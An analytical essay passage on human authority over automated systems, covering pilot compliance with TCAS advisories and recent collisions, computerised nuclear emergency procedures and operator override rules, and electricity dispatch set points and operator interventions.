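According to a legal assessment on SKYbrary, it is clear when the controller's duty to separate aircraft lapses, but further criteria are needed to decide which other aircraft count as affected. The assessment also cites an ICAO manual under which controllers should learn that collision-avoidance equipment does not alter the responsibilities of pilots and controllers. These provisions are compatible if the pilot in command is responsible for the flight throughout and the controller's duty to separate it is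 only suspended. But a manoeuvre could then take the aircraft towards a third one that the crew doesn't know about, while the controller is not responsible for keeping them apart. The danger is probably small. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar data for Eurocontrol and found no advisory that involved more than one threat.

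### Why the order of priority is fixed

At Überlingen both aircraft descended because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance software, TCAS. A rule that always favored either one would prevent this. But favoring the controller would not help when the controller has missed the conflict, and TCAS exists for those cases. TCAS also has better information. FlightGlobal's report explained that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the equipment on board, especially when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. SKYbrary's *ACAS* guidance for controllers adds that the software re-evaluates its advisories every second.

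Coordination between aircraft only partly explains the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory, but both aircraft received one in only 172 of them. In the other 84 per cent, no second crew was acting on a paired advisory, so a refusal would not have disrupted another crew's manoeuvre. But pilots cannot reliably tell which kind of encounter they are in, and they have only seconds to respond. The rule therefore has to cover every encounter if crews are to comply in the coordinated ones.

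### How often crews comply

Michalski and Drozdowski used 12 months of radar data from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They assessed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and measured compliance in two ways.

The strict method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the software ordered. By that standard, crews followed 37.9 per cent of advisories. Method B allows for ICAO's five-second reaction time and quarter-of-g acceleration. It counts an advisory as followed if the aircraft has reached the speed it could have achieved by then, give or take 300 feet a minute. This raised the figure to 55.0 per cent.

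The difference matters because about two-thirds of advisories are orders to level off. Take an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute. Its pilot reacts after exactly five seconds, then slows the climb at a quarter of g, which takes off about 483 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing:

2,100 − (3 × 483) ≈ 650 feet a minute

The pilot has done everything the designers expect, but Method A cannot count the advisory as followed and can even class such a response as flying the opposite way. *What's Going On Up There?*, an earlier article by the same researchers (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported that crews had flown 34 per cent of advisories in the opposite direction. Under Method B, the share is about one per cent. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated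 the 34 per cent figure and called the trend alarming.

Orders to climb or descend had much worse results than orders to level off. The table adds up the counts that Michalski and Drozdowski give for Method B at eight seconds.

| Order | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
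| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% | 5% |

Crews did best when an order to climb or descend matched what the aircraft was already doing. Of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when the software told them to climb or descend, only two had fully complied after eight seconds, and 24 showed no response. Both aircraft at Überlingen were flying level. The sample is small, and some of those crews may have been only a second or two late. Radar also updates about every four seconds, so the timing is imprecise. But even after 12 and 16 seconds, full compliance with climb and descend orders was still about a third at best.

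It is harder to establish how much this endangers anyone. Among close encounters with a single order to descend, the four crews who followed it under Method A passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet. The twelve that responded too little averaged 295 feet, and the two that went the wrong way averaged 60 feet. Separation fell as responses got worse, as one would expect, but there were far too few encounters to estimate a collision risk.

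The researchers did not study why crews failed to comply, but they repeat a common explanation for late responses to level-off orders, which is that many pilots wait until they reach the height the controller assigned. TCAS often issues these orders to aircraft that are climbing or descending fast towards levels 1,000 feet apart. The controller has separated them correctly and both crews intend to stop in time, but TCAS does not take this plan into account. Ignoring the order in favour of the clearance is a mild version of what the Tupolev's crew did, and the habit is hard to break because it usually ends well.

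Simpler conflicts between advisories and controllers' instructions have also continued. A 2017 Eurocontrol study, available through SKYbrary, describes one crew that reversed an advisory to follow the controller and another that ignored later advisories for the same reason. Both studies appeared long after the priority rule took effect.

Pilots also get little practice. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would average more than nine years between advisories. Airlines have begun to watch crews' responses more closely, and IATA, their trade association, planned to add Method B measures to its flight-data dashboard in 2025. Such monitoring could make crews accountable for harmless hesitations that nobody would have noticed before.

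The duty to obey also has no effect when the software is off. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 14 days of airline flights and found that collision avoidance was not operating on 1.4 per cent. On another 0.6 per cent, it was in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no orders. They believed this was mostly because the crew had selected the wrong setting. Other aircraft treat a flight in that mode as if it had no TCAS and cannot coordinate with it.

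### Letting the autopilot obey

One response to poor compliance is to automate the manoeuvre. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to follow advisories without any action by the crew, partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50skyshades. If the autopilot is on, it flies the climb or descent. If it is off, the pilot's display shows how to fly the manoeuvre. Airbus pairs this function with a second one that reduces advisories in crowded airspace by easing the aircraft's climb or descent as it approaches its assigned level, so that TCAS is less likely to predict a collision.

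When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the crew has to disconnect the autopilot to refuse. Hesitating then counts as consent, whereas if a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, hesitating is a temporary refusal, even if unintended. In military terms, the crew has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The pilot in command is as responsible for the flight as before, and now has to monitor the manoeuvre as well as decide whether to allow it.

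Pilots do not always comply fully with TCAS resolution advisories. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that crews complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of test runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automating the response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. The published summary does not give a cause, but pilots may well take over when they see the autopilot climbing towards the traffic. If that is the reason, pilots lose confidence in the automation when its instruction looks strangest, which is also when obeying it takes the most trust.

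### Orders from a table

The second response is to give better orders. TCAS II chooses its orders with rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over the years. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that computers calculate before the equipment is installed. Designers describe an encounter by the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time left until they are closest and any order already in force. They assign a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller penalties to issuing an order, strengthening it or reversing it. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected penalty for each possible order in every situation. In flight, the equipment estimates its situation, looks up the penalties and picks the order with the lowest one.

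A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an order carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near-collision without an order is one in 100, the expected penalty is 10. An order that cuts the chance to one in 1,000 brings the total to 5 + 1 = 6, so the equipment issues it. If the chance without an order is only four in 1,000, the expected penalty is 4. An order that cuts this chance tenfold raises the total to 5.4, so the equipment doesn't issue it.

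This is a more explicit way of deciding when a crew should have to obey, but someone still has to judge how much worse a collision is than a needless order. The calculation also depends on an assumption about how pilots will respond. A table calculated for crews who react in five seconds gives less suitable orders to crews who respond late or hardly at all, so the compliance figures still matter even with better software.

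### Washington, 2025: no order, then false ones

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where the jet was about to land. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a statement from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

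The jet's TCAS worked as designed. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that it issued no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low. TCAS II withholds these orders below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where an order to descend could be fatal and aircraft near a runway would set off many needless alerts. The collision happened at about 300 feet. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. Its crew, wearing night-vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight and were flying above the maximum height published for their route.

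The controllers were relying on visual separation, under which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. In its finding of probable cause, reproduced in FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on earlier warnings. It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation. The priority rule had no bearing on the accident because the software gave no order. The crews had fallen back on visual identification, which ICAO warns in its notes on advisories is unreliable at night.

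The investigators looked at whether software could have done more to prevent the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the agency's board, describes simulations in which the helicopter carried a developmental version of ACAS X for rotorcraft. The risk of a near-collision fell by more than half, even with no change to the heights at which the jet's own system stops giving orders. The board also considered systems that give spoken details of traffic, such as its direction, its distance and whether it is descending. These systems give no orders, so pilots must still choose the manoeuvre, but they know where to look.

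Just over a month later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching the same airport received orders to avoid aircraft that weren't there. The false advisories affected at least a dozen flights, some of which abandoned their landings (Shepardson, 2025, *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*). In Michalski and Drozdowski's data, crews across core European airspace received about three and a half first advisories a day, so this one airport had as many in a day as that whole region has in more than three.

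Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the false TCAS alerts on counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the US Navy. He said the equipment used the same radio band as TCAS and that the FAA had warned both agencies about interference. At a hearing, the acting head of the FAA told Cruz that this account was correct (FlightGlobal). The Secret Service denied involvement (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*), but Democrats on the House Transportation Committee wrote in a letter that the FAA had determined the service ran its system outside the requirements the two had agreed on.

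### What a duty to obey asks of the software

The pilots who abandoned their landings on 1 March did what the rules required. They could not tell a false order from a real one, and seeing no other aircraft would not have entitled them to ignore it. The events also supported the argument that a false alarm leads only to a brief climb.

But that argument depends on false orders being rare and scattered. Interference can give many crews in one place a false order within hours, and each crew that climbs away from a landing adds to the traffic a controller has to fit in. Pilots could also come to doubt the next advisory. One Republic Airways crew got its alert at about 1,200 feet, not far above the height at which TCAS stops giving orders, and had little time to weigh it. A low average rate of false alarms does not protect against this. The software's radio signals also need protection from outside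 interference, which no crew, airline or manufacturer can provide alone.

Someone also needs the authority to suspend the duty to obey when the software's orders are wrong. Individual crews are a poor choice. If a crew hears others report false alerts and switches to warnings only, it also loses protection from a real conflict, and other aircraft can no longer coordinate with it. A regulator or the air traffic authority can see the pattern across flights and could close the airspace or stop the interference. The January collision shows that pilots trained to obey an order must also know when the software cannot give one, or they may take the absence of an order to mean that the way is clear.

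### Software that flies, and software that collaborates

Emergency landing systems take control of the aircraft instead of advising the pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, is meant for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself when the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft, broadcasting its actions to controllers and other traffic on the way. Controllers cannot give it instructions, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way. A pilot who is able to fly can disconnect it and take back control.

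TCAS relies on the crew to tell the controller about its orders. Autoland both acts and announces what it is doing, so people on the ground know sooner what to expect. It can take on so much because it was built for situations in which nobody can disagree with it. A conscious crew would have to decide whether to let it continue, and would be responsible for the flight either way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to grade such arrangements for systems that use machine learning. Its 2024 guidance sets out three levels, the first two of which cover software that works with a crew. At level 1, the AI gathers and analyses information or supports a decision, and the person has full authority. Level 2, teaming, has two forms. In cooperation, the software carries out tasks towards the user's goal under a division of work fixed in advance, and the person directs it and can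 override it. In collaboration, the person has only partial authority, and the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation and can change their plan and reallocate tasks as they go. Level 3, advanced automation, leaves people with limited authority or none.

These classes specify how much authority the person has, which the older ten-level ladder does not. But like the ladder, they describe a system's design rather than the rules around it. If the scheme covered TCAS II, which does not use machine learning, an advisory that a pilot flies by hand would look like level 1 support, although the pilot must obey it. A developer could therefore certify a system as an assistant, and an airline could then instruct its crews always to follow it, removing much of the authority the classification depended on.

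## Nuclear control rooms: crews guided by computerised emergency procedures

Nuclear control room crews already had to follow written emergency procedures before software was introduced. Engineers prepared these procedures in advance, when they had time to analyse what might go wrong. A computerised procedure displays the instructions on a screen. More advanced versions also read the plant's instruments, determine whether each condition holds and show the crew which step comes next. The software therefore directs people who are already trained to comply. They usually have minutes or hours to think about its directions, far longer than a pilot has.

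### The crew and the paper procedure

A typical American crew has two reactor operators at the control boards and a senior operator in charge of them. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a senior operator is licensed both to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators. American plants also have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the supervisor on the plant's overall condition and doesn't work the controls. Korean crews have a shift supervisor and separate operators for the reactor, the turbine and the electrical systems.

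In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed staff for each shift. It did so because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

That accident also changed emergency procedures. Crews previously had to identify the fault before they could choose the right procedure. The industry then introduced symptom-based procedures, in which instrument readings determine the steps a crew takes to keep the core cooled, even if nobody yet knows what has broken.

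With a paper procedure, the supervisor reads out a step, an operator finds the reading on the boards and reports it, and the supervisor decides whether the condition holds. Crews at Beznau, a Swiss plant, worked this way before their procedures were computerised, according to NS Energy. When the supervisor orders an action, the operator repeats the order and the supervisor confirms it. This method is slow, but everyone hears which step the crew has reached, and at least two people handle each reading.

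A supervisor using paper procedures may have several open at once, along with a list of conditions to keep checking throughout. People can easily skip steps, lose their place or miss an instruction to switch to another procedure. Computers are good at preventing these mistakes.

### Three types of computerised procedure

*Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) reproduces a classification of computerised procedure systems from IEEE 1786, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. A Type 1 system displays the procedure and provides links between its parts. A Type 2 system also shows live plant data within the steps, evaluates the conditions and displays the result, and it can link to controls on a separate system. A Type 3 system has controls within the procedure and can evaluate a predefined sequence of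 steps when an operator tells it to. IEEE approved the current edition of the standard, *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*, in February 2026.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a small pipe breaks and emergency pumps start injecting water into the reactor's cooling system. The crew must eventually decide whether to stop them. Stopping too early could leave the core short of water, as happened at Three Mile Island, while running them too long could overfill the system. In a simplified version of the procedure, the crew stops the pumps if the coolant is well below its boiling point, there is enough water in the system, the steam generators can remove heat, and the pressure is stable or rising. Otherwise, the crew leaves the pumps on and goes to a different step.

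| | Reads the instruments | Judges the conditions | Chooses the branch | Stops the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Operators | Supervisor | Supervisor | Operator, on the supervisor's order |
| Type 1 | Operators | Supervisor | Supervisor, by following a link | Operator, on the supervisor's order |
| Type 2 | Software | Software | Supervisor, after seeing the software's result | Operator, using a separate control |
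| Type 3 | Software | Software | Supervisor, perhaps after the software has evaluated several steps | Whoever is using the procedure screen |

Type 2 changes authority the most, even though the software still can't stop a pump. The supervisor formally makes the same decision as before, but now sees four conditions marked as met instead of hearing four readings. With Type 3, one person could see the result and stop the pumps without anyone else speaking. The plant has to specify in its own rules whether that is allowed.

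The condition that pressure is "stable or rising" also needs more judgement than it seems to. In a made-up example, the software compares the pressure with its value a minute earlier and ignores any fall of less than 0.05 megapascals, because readings always fluctuate a little. A leak that lowers the pressure by 0.04 megapascals a minute would pass every check, but after half an hour the total fall would be:

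0.04 × 30 = 1.2 megapascals

An operator looking at a chart of the last half hour would notice this at once. The programmer could have the software compare readings over a longer period, but it might then react slowly to a sudden change. Whoever chooses the period makes part of the supervisor's decision, perhaps years before the accident and without knowing its circumstances.

### What happens to the team

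Roth and O'Hara (2002), in *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, studied a plant that had added computerised procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays to a conventional control room. They watched crews train for plant disturbances on a full simulator and interviewed the operators. Supervisors could now see plant readings themselves, so they asked the board operators for fewer. The supervisors also got through the procedures faster and felt less mental strain.

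The board operators spent less time fetching readings and more time watching the plant. This gave the crew two independent views of it, the supervisor's through the procedure and the operators' through the alarms and displays. Roth and O'Hara thought this could help crew members catch each other's mistakes, but only if they told one another what they saw. Unlike the paper procedure, the software did not force them to talk. Operators wanted to know how far the supervisor had got in the procedure, and some felt they now had more individual responsibility.

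Gertman and colleagues describe the same change as a risk. When each operator can see the status of the procedure on a screen, the crew may stop calling out steps and repeating orders, and so lose the second check. The plant could preserve that check by, for example, requiring supervisors to announce each change of branch, but this would lose some of the time saved.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani found a similar effect on flight decks in 1992. In their simulator study, crews discussed fewer pieces of information the more automated their checklist was. Pilots with paper checklists were also less likely to shut down an engine unnecessarily.

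### Errors and time in the simulator

The most impressive results for computerised procedures come from the training simulator of the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. In 1990, Spurgin and colleagues compared software that tracked the emergency procedures with paper flowcharts. Six crews took part in the first phase and twelve in the second, half using each format. The flowchart crews made about twice as many errors and failed to recover from 65 per cent of them, compared with 27 per cent for the software crews. These figures imply that the flowchart crews left nearly five times as many errors uncorrected.

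In one loss-of-coolant scenario, the water level was below the top of the reactor fuel for a total of 325 seconds with flowcharts and 92.5 seconds with software. Unlike the error counts, this measure doesn't depend on whether the crew followed the procedure exactly. But the researchers did not report such plant measurements in detail for the other scenarios.

The error counts are much less convincing. The researchers counted any departure from the path the software had chosen as an error, even for crews who couldn't see the software. They told the software crews to follow that path exactly but gave the flowchart crews no equivalent instruction. Neither group had much experience with its format, and one crew that studied the flowcharts beforehand responded about as quickly as the software crews.

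The software crews were most likely to make errors in communicating with the board operators, whereas the flowchart crews' errors were mostly misreadings of the procedure. One supervisor ordered the reactor's automatic depressurisation twice because the display was slow to show that it had already happened. Supervisors tended to follow the accident mainly through the procedure screen, while crew members who could not see the screen worried about not knowing how far the procedure had got.

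Other experiments had results less favourable to software. At North Carolina State University, eight teams of two licensed operators ran a scaled-down reactor facility with paper and with software. They started responding to accidents sooner with paper, but the time they took to finish did not differ significantly. Their error rate was four times higher with paper than with software in a small loss-of-coolant accident, but no different when a steam generator tube broke. They reported the same workload with both. Errors were departures from an "optimal" order of steps, so even looking ahead in the procedure could count as one.

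At Norway's Halden reactor, 14 operators took longer to find the right procedure with an early computerised system than with paper. They were no faster at carrying it out, and they made slightly more errors, though that difference could have been due to chance. A later review suggested that they were slow partly because they didn't yet trust the software and kept checking it. If so, some of the time that software saves comes from operators checking less. The crews that Roth and O'Hara observed compromised by comparing the software's conclusion with the alarms and control boards, without rereading every part of a step.

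These studies are old, and modern displays are faster. The studies are reasonable evidence that software helps crews keep their place in a procedure and often helps them finish sooner. They are much weaker evidence about the accidents that matter most, in which several things fail at once and the procedure doesn't quite fit.

### When the procedure takes the wrong branch

The crews that Roth and O'Hara watched sometimes ended up in the wrong part of a procedure because the programmers had oversimplified a step. The crews usually noticed and soon returned to the right part. But they had learned the procedures on paper and knew what each part was for, and the simulated accidents were fairly simple. Operators who have only ever used the software may be worse at spotting such mistakes.

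Blackman and Nelson reported in 1988 that operators testing computerised procedures for a low-pressure cooling water injection system tended to believe the software even when it was wrong. They kept trying to carry out its recommendations after equipment failures had made this impossible. When the software also chose the procedure, the operators said they thought less and acted as "switch-turners". They showed this automation bias even though they could have checked the plant themselves.

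Good crews do more than carry out the steps of a procedure. In 1994, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis gave crews from two American utilities simulated accidents that were hard to handle by simply following the paper procedure. One was a leak of reactor coolant through a connected system. The operators formed their own explanation of what was happening and checked whether the procedure was achieving its purpose. When the procedure seemed to be failing, they changed their path through it. Researchers who count every departure from a procedure as an error would have scored this as poor performance.

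The French utility EDF tried to protect this kind of judgement when it designed computerised procedures for its N4 reactors. In an early version, the operators answered yes or no at each step and the computer checked their answers, highlighting any that differed from its own. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the software proposes an answer and a person checks it. It also addresses Woods's complaint about duplicated work, because the software does the second calculation. EDF's stated principle was that the operators should make the final decisions.

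Six crews tested an early version on the N4 simulator. They wanted the software to alert them when a condition in an earlier step had changed, but not to move them back to that step automatically. The tests also showed that operators needed to be able to override the software because they might have information it lacked.

In 1997, Jeffroy and Charron described a simulator assessment by France's nuclear safety institute. Checking every answer caught individual mistakes, but operators concentrating on one step after another easily lost sight of the whole accident. They found it hard to disagree with the software's guidance, especially when it was very detailed. Some reset the procedure to see how they had reached a particular step.

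The institute also found that the software sometimes gave bad advice because it lacked information about the state of the plant. For example, an operator had to tell the computer when a pump without a sensor was out of service. After a crew overruled the software, its assessment of the accident began to differ from theirs, and its later advice became harder to interpret. A control-room crew may have to keep using the software for hours after overruling it, whereas pilots who refuse a collision-avoidance order only have to get through the encounter. EDF corrected these problems in the N4 system. Gertman and colleagues report that French plants have since had success with a more automated feature, in which the software selects the procedure.

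They also asked whether an operator should need the supervisor's agreement to override a computerised procedure, but left the question open. At least one system they knew of gave control to a single operator, identified by a personal code or biometric data. Some shutdown procedures take 14 to 18 hours, which is longer than a shift. If nobody transfers control at the handover, the next operator may be unable to override the software despite having the authority to do so.

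In its requirements for new reactors, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, took a clearer position on disagreements between operators and software. It said the software should check the operators' decisions and automatically record any disagreement, but the operators should have final authority over whether to proceed. Such a record helps investigators and could expose faults in the procedure, but it could also discourage operators from disagreeing, since an override that turns out badly will be easy to find.

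### Who may depart from the rules

American law gives nuclear plants an emergency power similar to the pilot's. The NRC proposed it in 1982 in *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*, and it is now section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets a plant depart from its licence or its technical specifications, which are the operating limits and other requirements attached to the licence. The departure must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious alternative within the rules that would protect the public equally well.

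The rule that allows departures from the licence and technical specifications doesn't mention software or emergency procedures. An operator who rejects a computer's choice of branch doesn't need to invoke the rule if the alternative stays within both documents. But technical specifications commonly require plants to implement their emergency procedures, so a serious departure from a procedure may also need approval under the rule. An action recommended by the software may need the same approval if it would breach an operating limit.

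Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator, so a reactor operator who thinks the procedure is wrong has to persuade someone else. The NRC explained in a proposed clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available. These staff need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement.

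Some people in the industry had thought the law required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, because a template for plants' security plans did. The NRC replied that plants could choose this arrangement but that the law did not require it. The NRC's reading fits a company's chain of command, but it could leave the decision to someone who has never run a control room. Aviation law, by contrast, gives final authority to the pilot in command even if an airline executive is on board.

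EDF's principle in France covers everyday disagreements with the software and leaves the final decision with the operators using the procedure. The American rule covers breaches of the licence and sets how senior the person who approves one must be. The two are compatible, and a plant needs a rule for both situations. The crew should know in advance which one it is dealing with.

### New reactors and smaller crews

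The NRC has since written a separate set of rules, Part 53, which was in the federal regulations by July 2026. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes. "Interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants need people to help limit the consequences of an accident, and they have operators and senior operators, as existing plants do. "Self-reliant-mitigation" plants are designed to do this without human help, and they have "generally licensed reactor operators", whose authority comes from a general licence instead of an individual one.

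Each plant must follow an NRC-approved staffing plan. For plants that depend on human action, federal regulations (eCFR) require the plan to explain, with supporting human-factors analysis, why the proposed number, positions and qualifications of operators are sufficient. The evidence on computerised procedures therefore matters more than it did under a fixed minimum crew size. A company could argue that software lets one person do the work of two, and the NRC would have to judge whether removing the second person also removed a useful check.

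These plans may also remove the independent adviser. The NRC guidance for reviewing them covers using other engineering expertise in place of a dedicated shift technical advisor. An engineer elsewhere could provide the same knowledge, but someone would have to think to ask, and the engineer would then have to learn what the crew was seeing before being able to help.

Part 53 still requires plants to have licensed people. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only licensed operators may work the controls, with a limited exception, and a suitably licensed person must be present when the plant loads fuel (unless it refuels while running). Part 53 also includes the emergency power to depart from the licence, but at a self-reliant plant a generally licensed reactor operator can approve its use. If the crew is small enough, the person following the procedure could also be the one who decides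 to abandon it, with no colleague to consult.

Designers of small modular reactors are working out how much of the procedure software should handle. Choi and Kim (2026) propose a scale for these reactors in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*. A scale could help a regulator compare designs, but the regulator would still have to consider the staffing plan, since the same software leaves a crew of one with fewer checks than a crew of three.

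Part 53 also lets automation refuse an instruction. Some reactors will adjust their output to follow demand for electricity, and a demand could arrive when the plant cannot safely meet it. The eCFR text allows this if an operator, an automatic protection system or "an automated control system" can immediately refuse such a demand. Any one of the three is enough, so the rule does not require a person to be able to refuse. It also does not distinguish between control systems that use fixed logic and those that use machine learning.

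## Electricity dispatch and data-centre cooling: operators who receive new set points every few minutes

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region. Its dispatch program calculates an output level, or set point, for each power station that follows demand, and issues a new one about every five minutes. A station can receive 288 set points a day, nearly all of them routine, whereas a pilot may go years without a collision-avoidance order. Google's data-centre cooling software also worked at intervals of about five minutes, and within two years it went from advising staff to controlling the equipment.

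### How the program sets each station's output

Power stations offer their output at a price, and the program looks for the cheapest combination that meets several constraints. According to PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, supply must match demand, some capacity must stay in reserve, power lines must stay within their limits, and no plant can exceed its maximum output or change its output too quickly.

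In a hypothetical grid, demand is 150 MW. Plant A offers 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and plant B offers 100 MW at $50. The program uses all of A and half of B, which costs (100 × 20) + (50 × 50) = $4,500 an hour. If the line from plant A can carry only 80 MW, plant B has to supply the other 70 MW. An operator who wants a safety margin can set the program to load the line to no more than 95 per cent of its limit.

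| | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,500 |
| Line carries at most 80 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 |
| Operator allows 95 per cent of the limit | 76 MW | 74 MW | $5,220 |

In the last row, a person has changed both plants' instructions without overriding the software. The crew at plant B receives only the figure 74, and they cannot tell from it that 4 MW came from someone's judgement.

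*Education* (Shah, 2024), a presentation by a PJM engineer, describes the dispatch cycle. Every five minutes, the program calculates five versions of the dispatch for a point ten minutes ahead. Solving them takes about a minute and a half, and reviewing them takes about two minutes. Operators can adjust the demand forecast, line margins and other inputs, then approve a version before the set points go out. According to PJM (2019), dispatchers generally rely on experience to judge whether the results make sense, and unusually high or low values are typical warning signs.

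The program also calculates each new set point as if the plant will follow the previous one. In one of Shah's examples, a plant is producing 60 MW, can change its output by 2 MW a minute, and has been told to go to 70. The program calculates that the plant can reach 70 in five minutes and uses that as its starting point. The plant could add another 10 MW in the next five minutes, so its new set point can be as high as 80. If the crew had decided to stay at 60 without telling anyone, the next run would use the same formula. It would start from 70 again and could set the target at 80 again, so the program would keep including power that the crew doesn't intend to supply.

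Shah also shows how the software can be wrong even when everyone has obeyed it. A line is overloaded, and more output from a solar farm would relieve it. The farm is producing 50 MW, but its owner has listed its maximum as 100 MW, so the program sets its target at 100 MW and treats the overload as solved. The extra 50 MW never arrives. The control room's live monitoring still shows the overload, and a dispatcher has to order another plant to change its output.

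The control-room operator and the plant crew can both refuse a set point, but they have different information. The operator sees the whole grid and can correct the program. The crew can decline for safety or equipment reasons, such as a failing pump, but needs to tell the control room so that someone can correct the inputs. At some plants, nobody handles the set point. In Western Australia, the grid operator AEMO dispatches some plants through automatic generation control, which adjusts their output electronically, and may require the others to acknowledge their instructions (AEMO, 2024).

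### Whether a set point is an order

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that US grid companies must follow, which call an order on the power grid an "Operating Instruction". NERC's *Rationale and Technical Justification*, which explains a 2014 draft of the communications standard, defines the term as "a command by operating personnel" responsible for running the grid in real time. The command must be to change or preserve the state or output of some part of the grid. The Canadian province of Alberta's version, AESO's *COM-002-AB-4* (2024), also defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel.

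The drafters wrote that they did not intend "Operating Instruction" to cover electronic instructions from one system to another. A 70 MW set point that the program sends to plant B is therefore not an Operating Instruction, but a dispatcher's phone call telling the plant to go to 70 MW is. The exclusion appears in the drafters' explanation and not in the definition, which leaves some room to argue that a set point counts if a dispatcher has approved it. The approval is a human decision and affects the plant just as a spoken command would.

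The distinction determines which safeguards apply. WECC's *COM-002-4*, a copy of the standard used in British Columbia, requires the person who gives a spoken instruction to confirm that the receiver has repeated it correctly, or to give it again. Nuclear crews do much the same. NERC supports the requirement with a study of nearly 400 switching mishaps at electric utilities, about 19 per cent of which came from communication failures. A second study, of dispatchers at 18 utilities, attributed 18 per cent of errors to such failures.

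Repeating an instruction back guards against mishearing and gives the receiver a chance to say that it looks wrong. The exclusion makes sense because a number sent electronically can't be misheard, and no crew could usefully repeat back 288 set points a day. But a crew that doubts an electronic set point has to telephone to say so.

The standard holds companies, not individual operators, accountable, and it is strictest in emergencies, when NERC's drafters wanted zero tolerance for failures to follow the spoken procedure. None of this applies to a set point sent by software, so the most detailed rules on how one person commands another barely cover most of the instructions a plant receives. Market rules or contracts may still oblige the plant to follow a set point, so the crew can't treat it as mere advice.

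### How often operators intervene

California's grid operator, the California ISO, has been able to block a five-minute dispatch since 2011. Staff and market participants had worried that sending out signals they already knew to be wrong could make problems on the grid worse. The operators review each dispatch before it goes out and can stop it, so they are closer to being on the loop than PJM's dispatchers, who approve each one. The software can also block a result itself, for instance if demand seems to have halved in five minutes.

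The California ISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) found that operators blocked about 33 per cent more intervals in 2025 than in 2024. They still blocked fewer than one in 290, judging by the report's chart, whose scale stops at 90 a quarter, out of about 26,000 five-minute intervals. The reasons included faulty sensor data and plants that the software models badly, such as pumped-storage stations.

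Operators also block instructions to start a plant, shut it down or change its configuration. In 2025, about 63 per cent of these blocked instructions were shutdowns. Operators may be cautious about shutdowns because a plant can take hours to restart.

Operators can also give their own orders. These manual dispatches supplied 0.41 per cent of demand in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent the year before. Much of this energy involved no disagreement with the five-minute program. More than half came from plants that operators had told to start or keep running at minimum output, mostly to meet needs that the previous day's market had not covered. Another 28 per cent would probably have been cheap enough to be used anyway.

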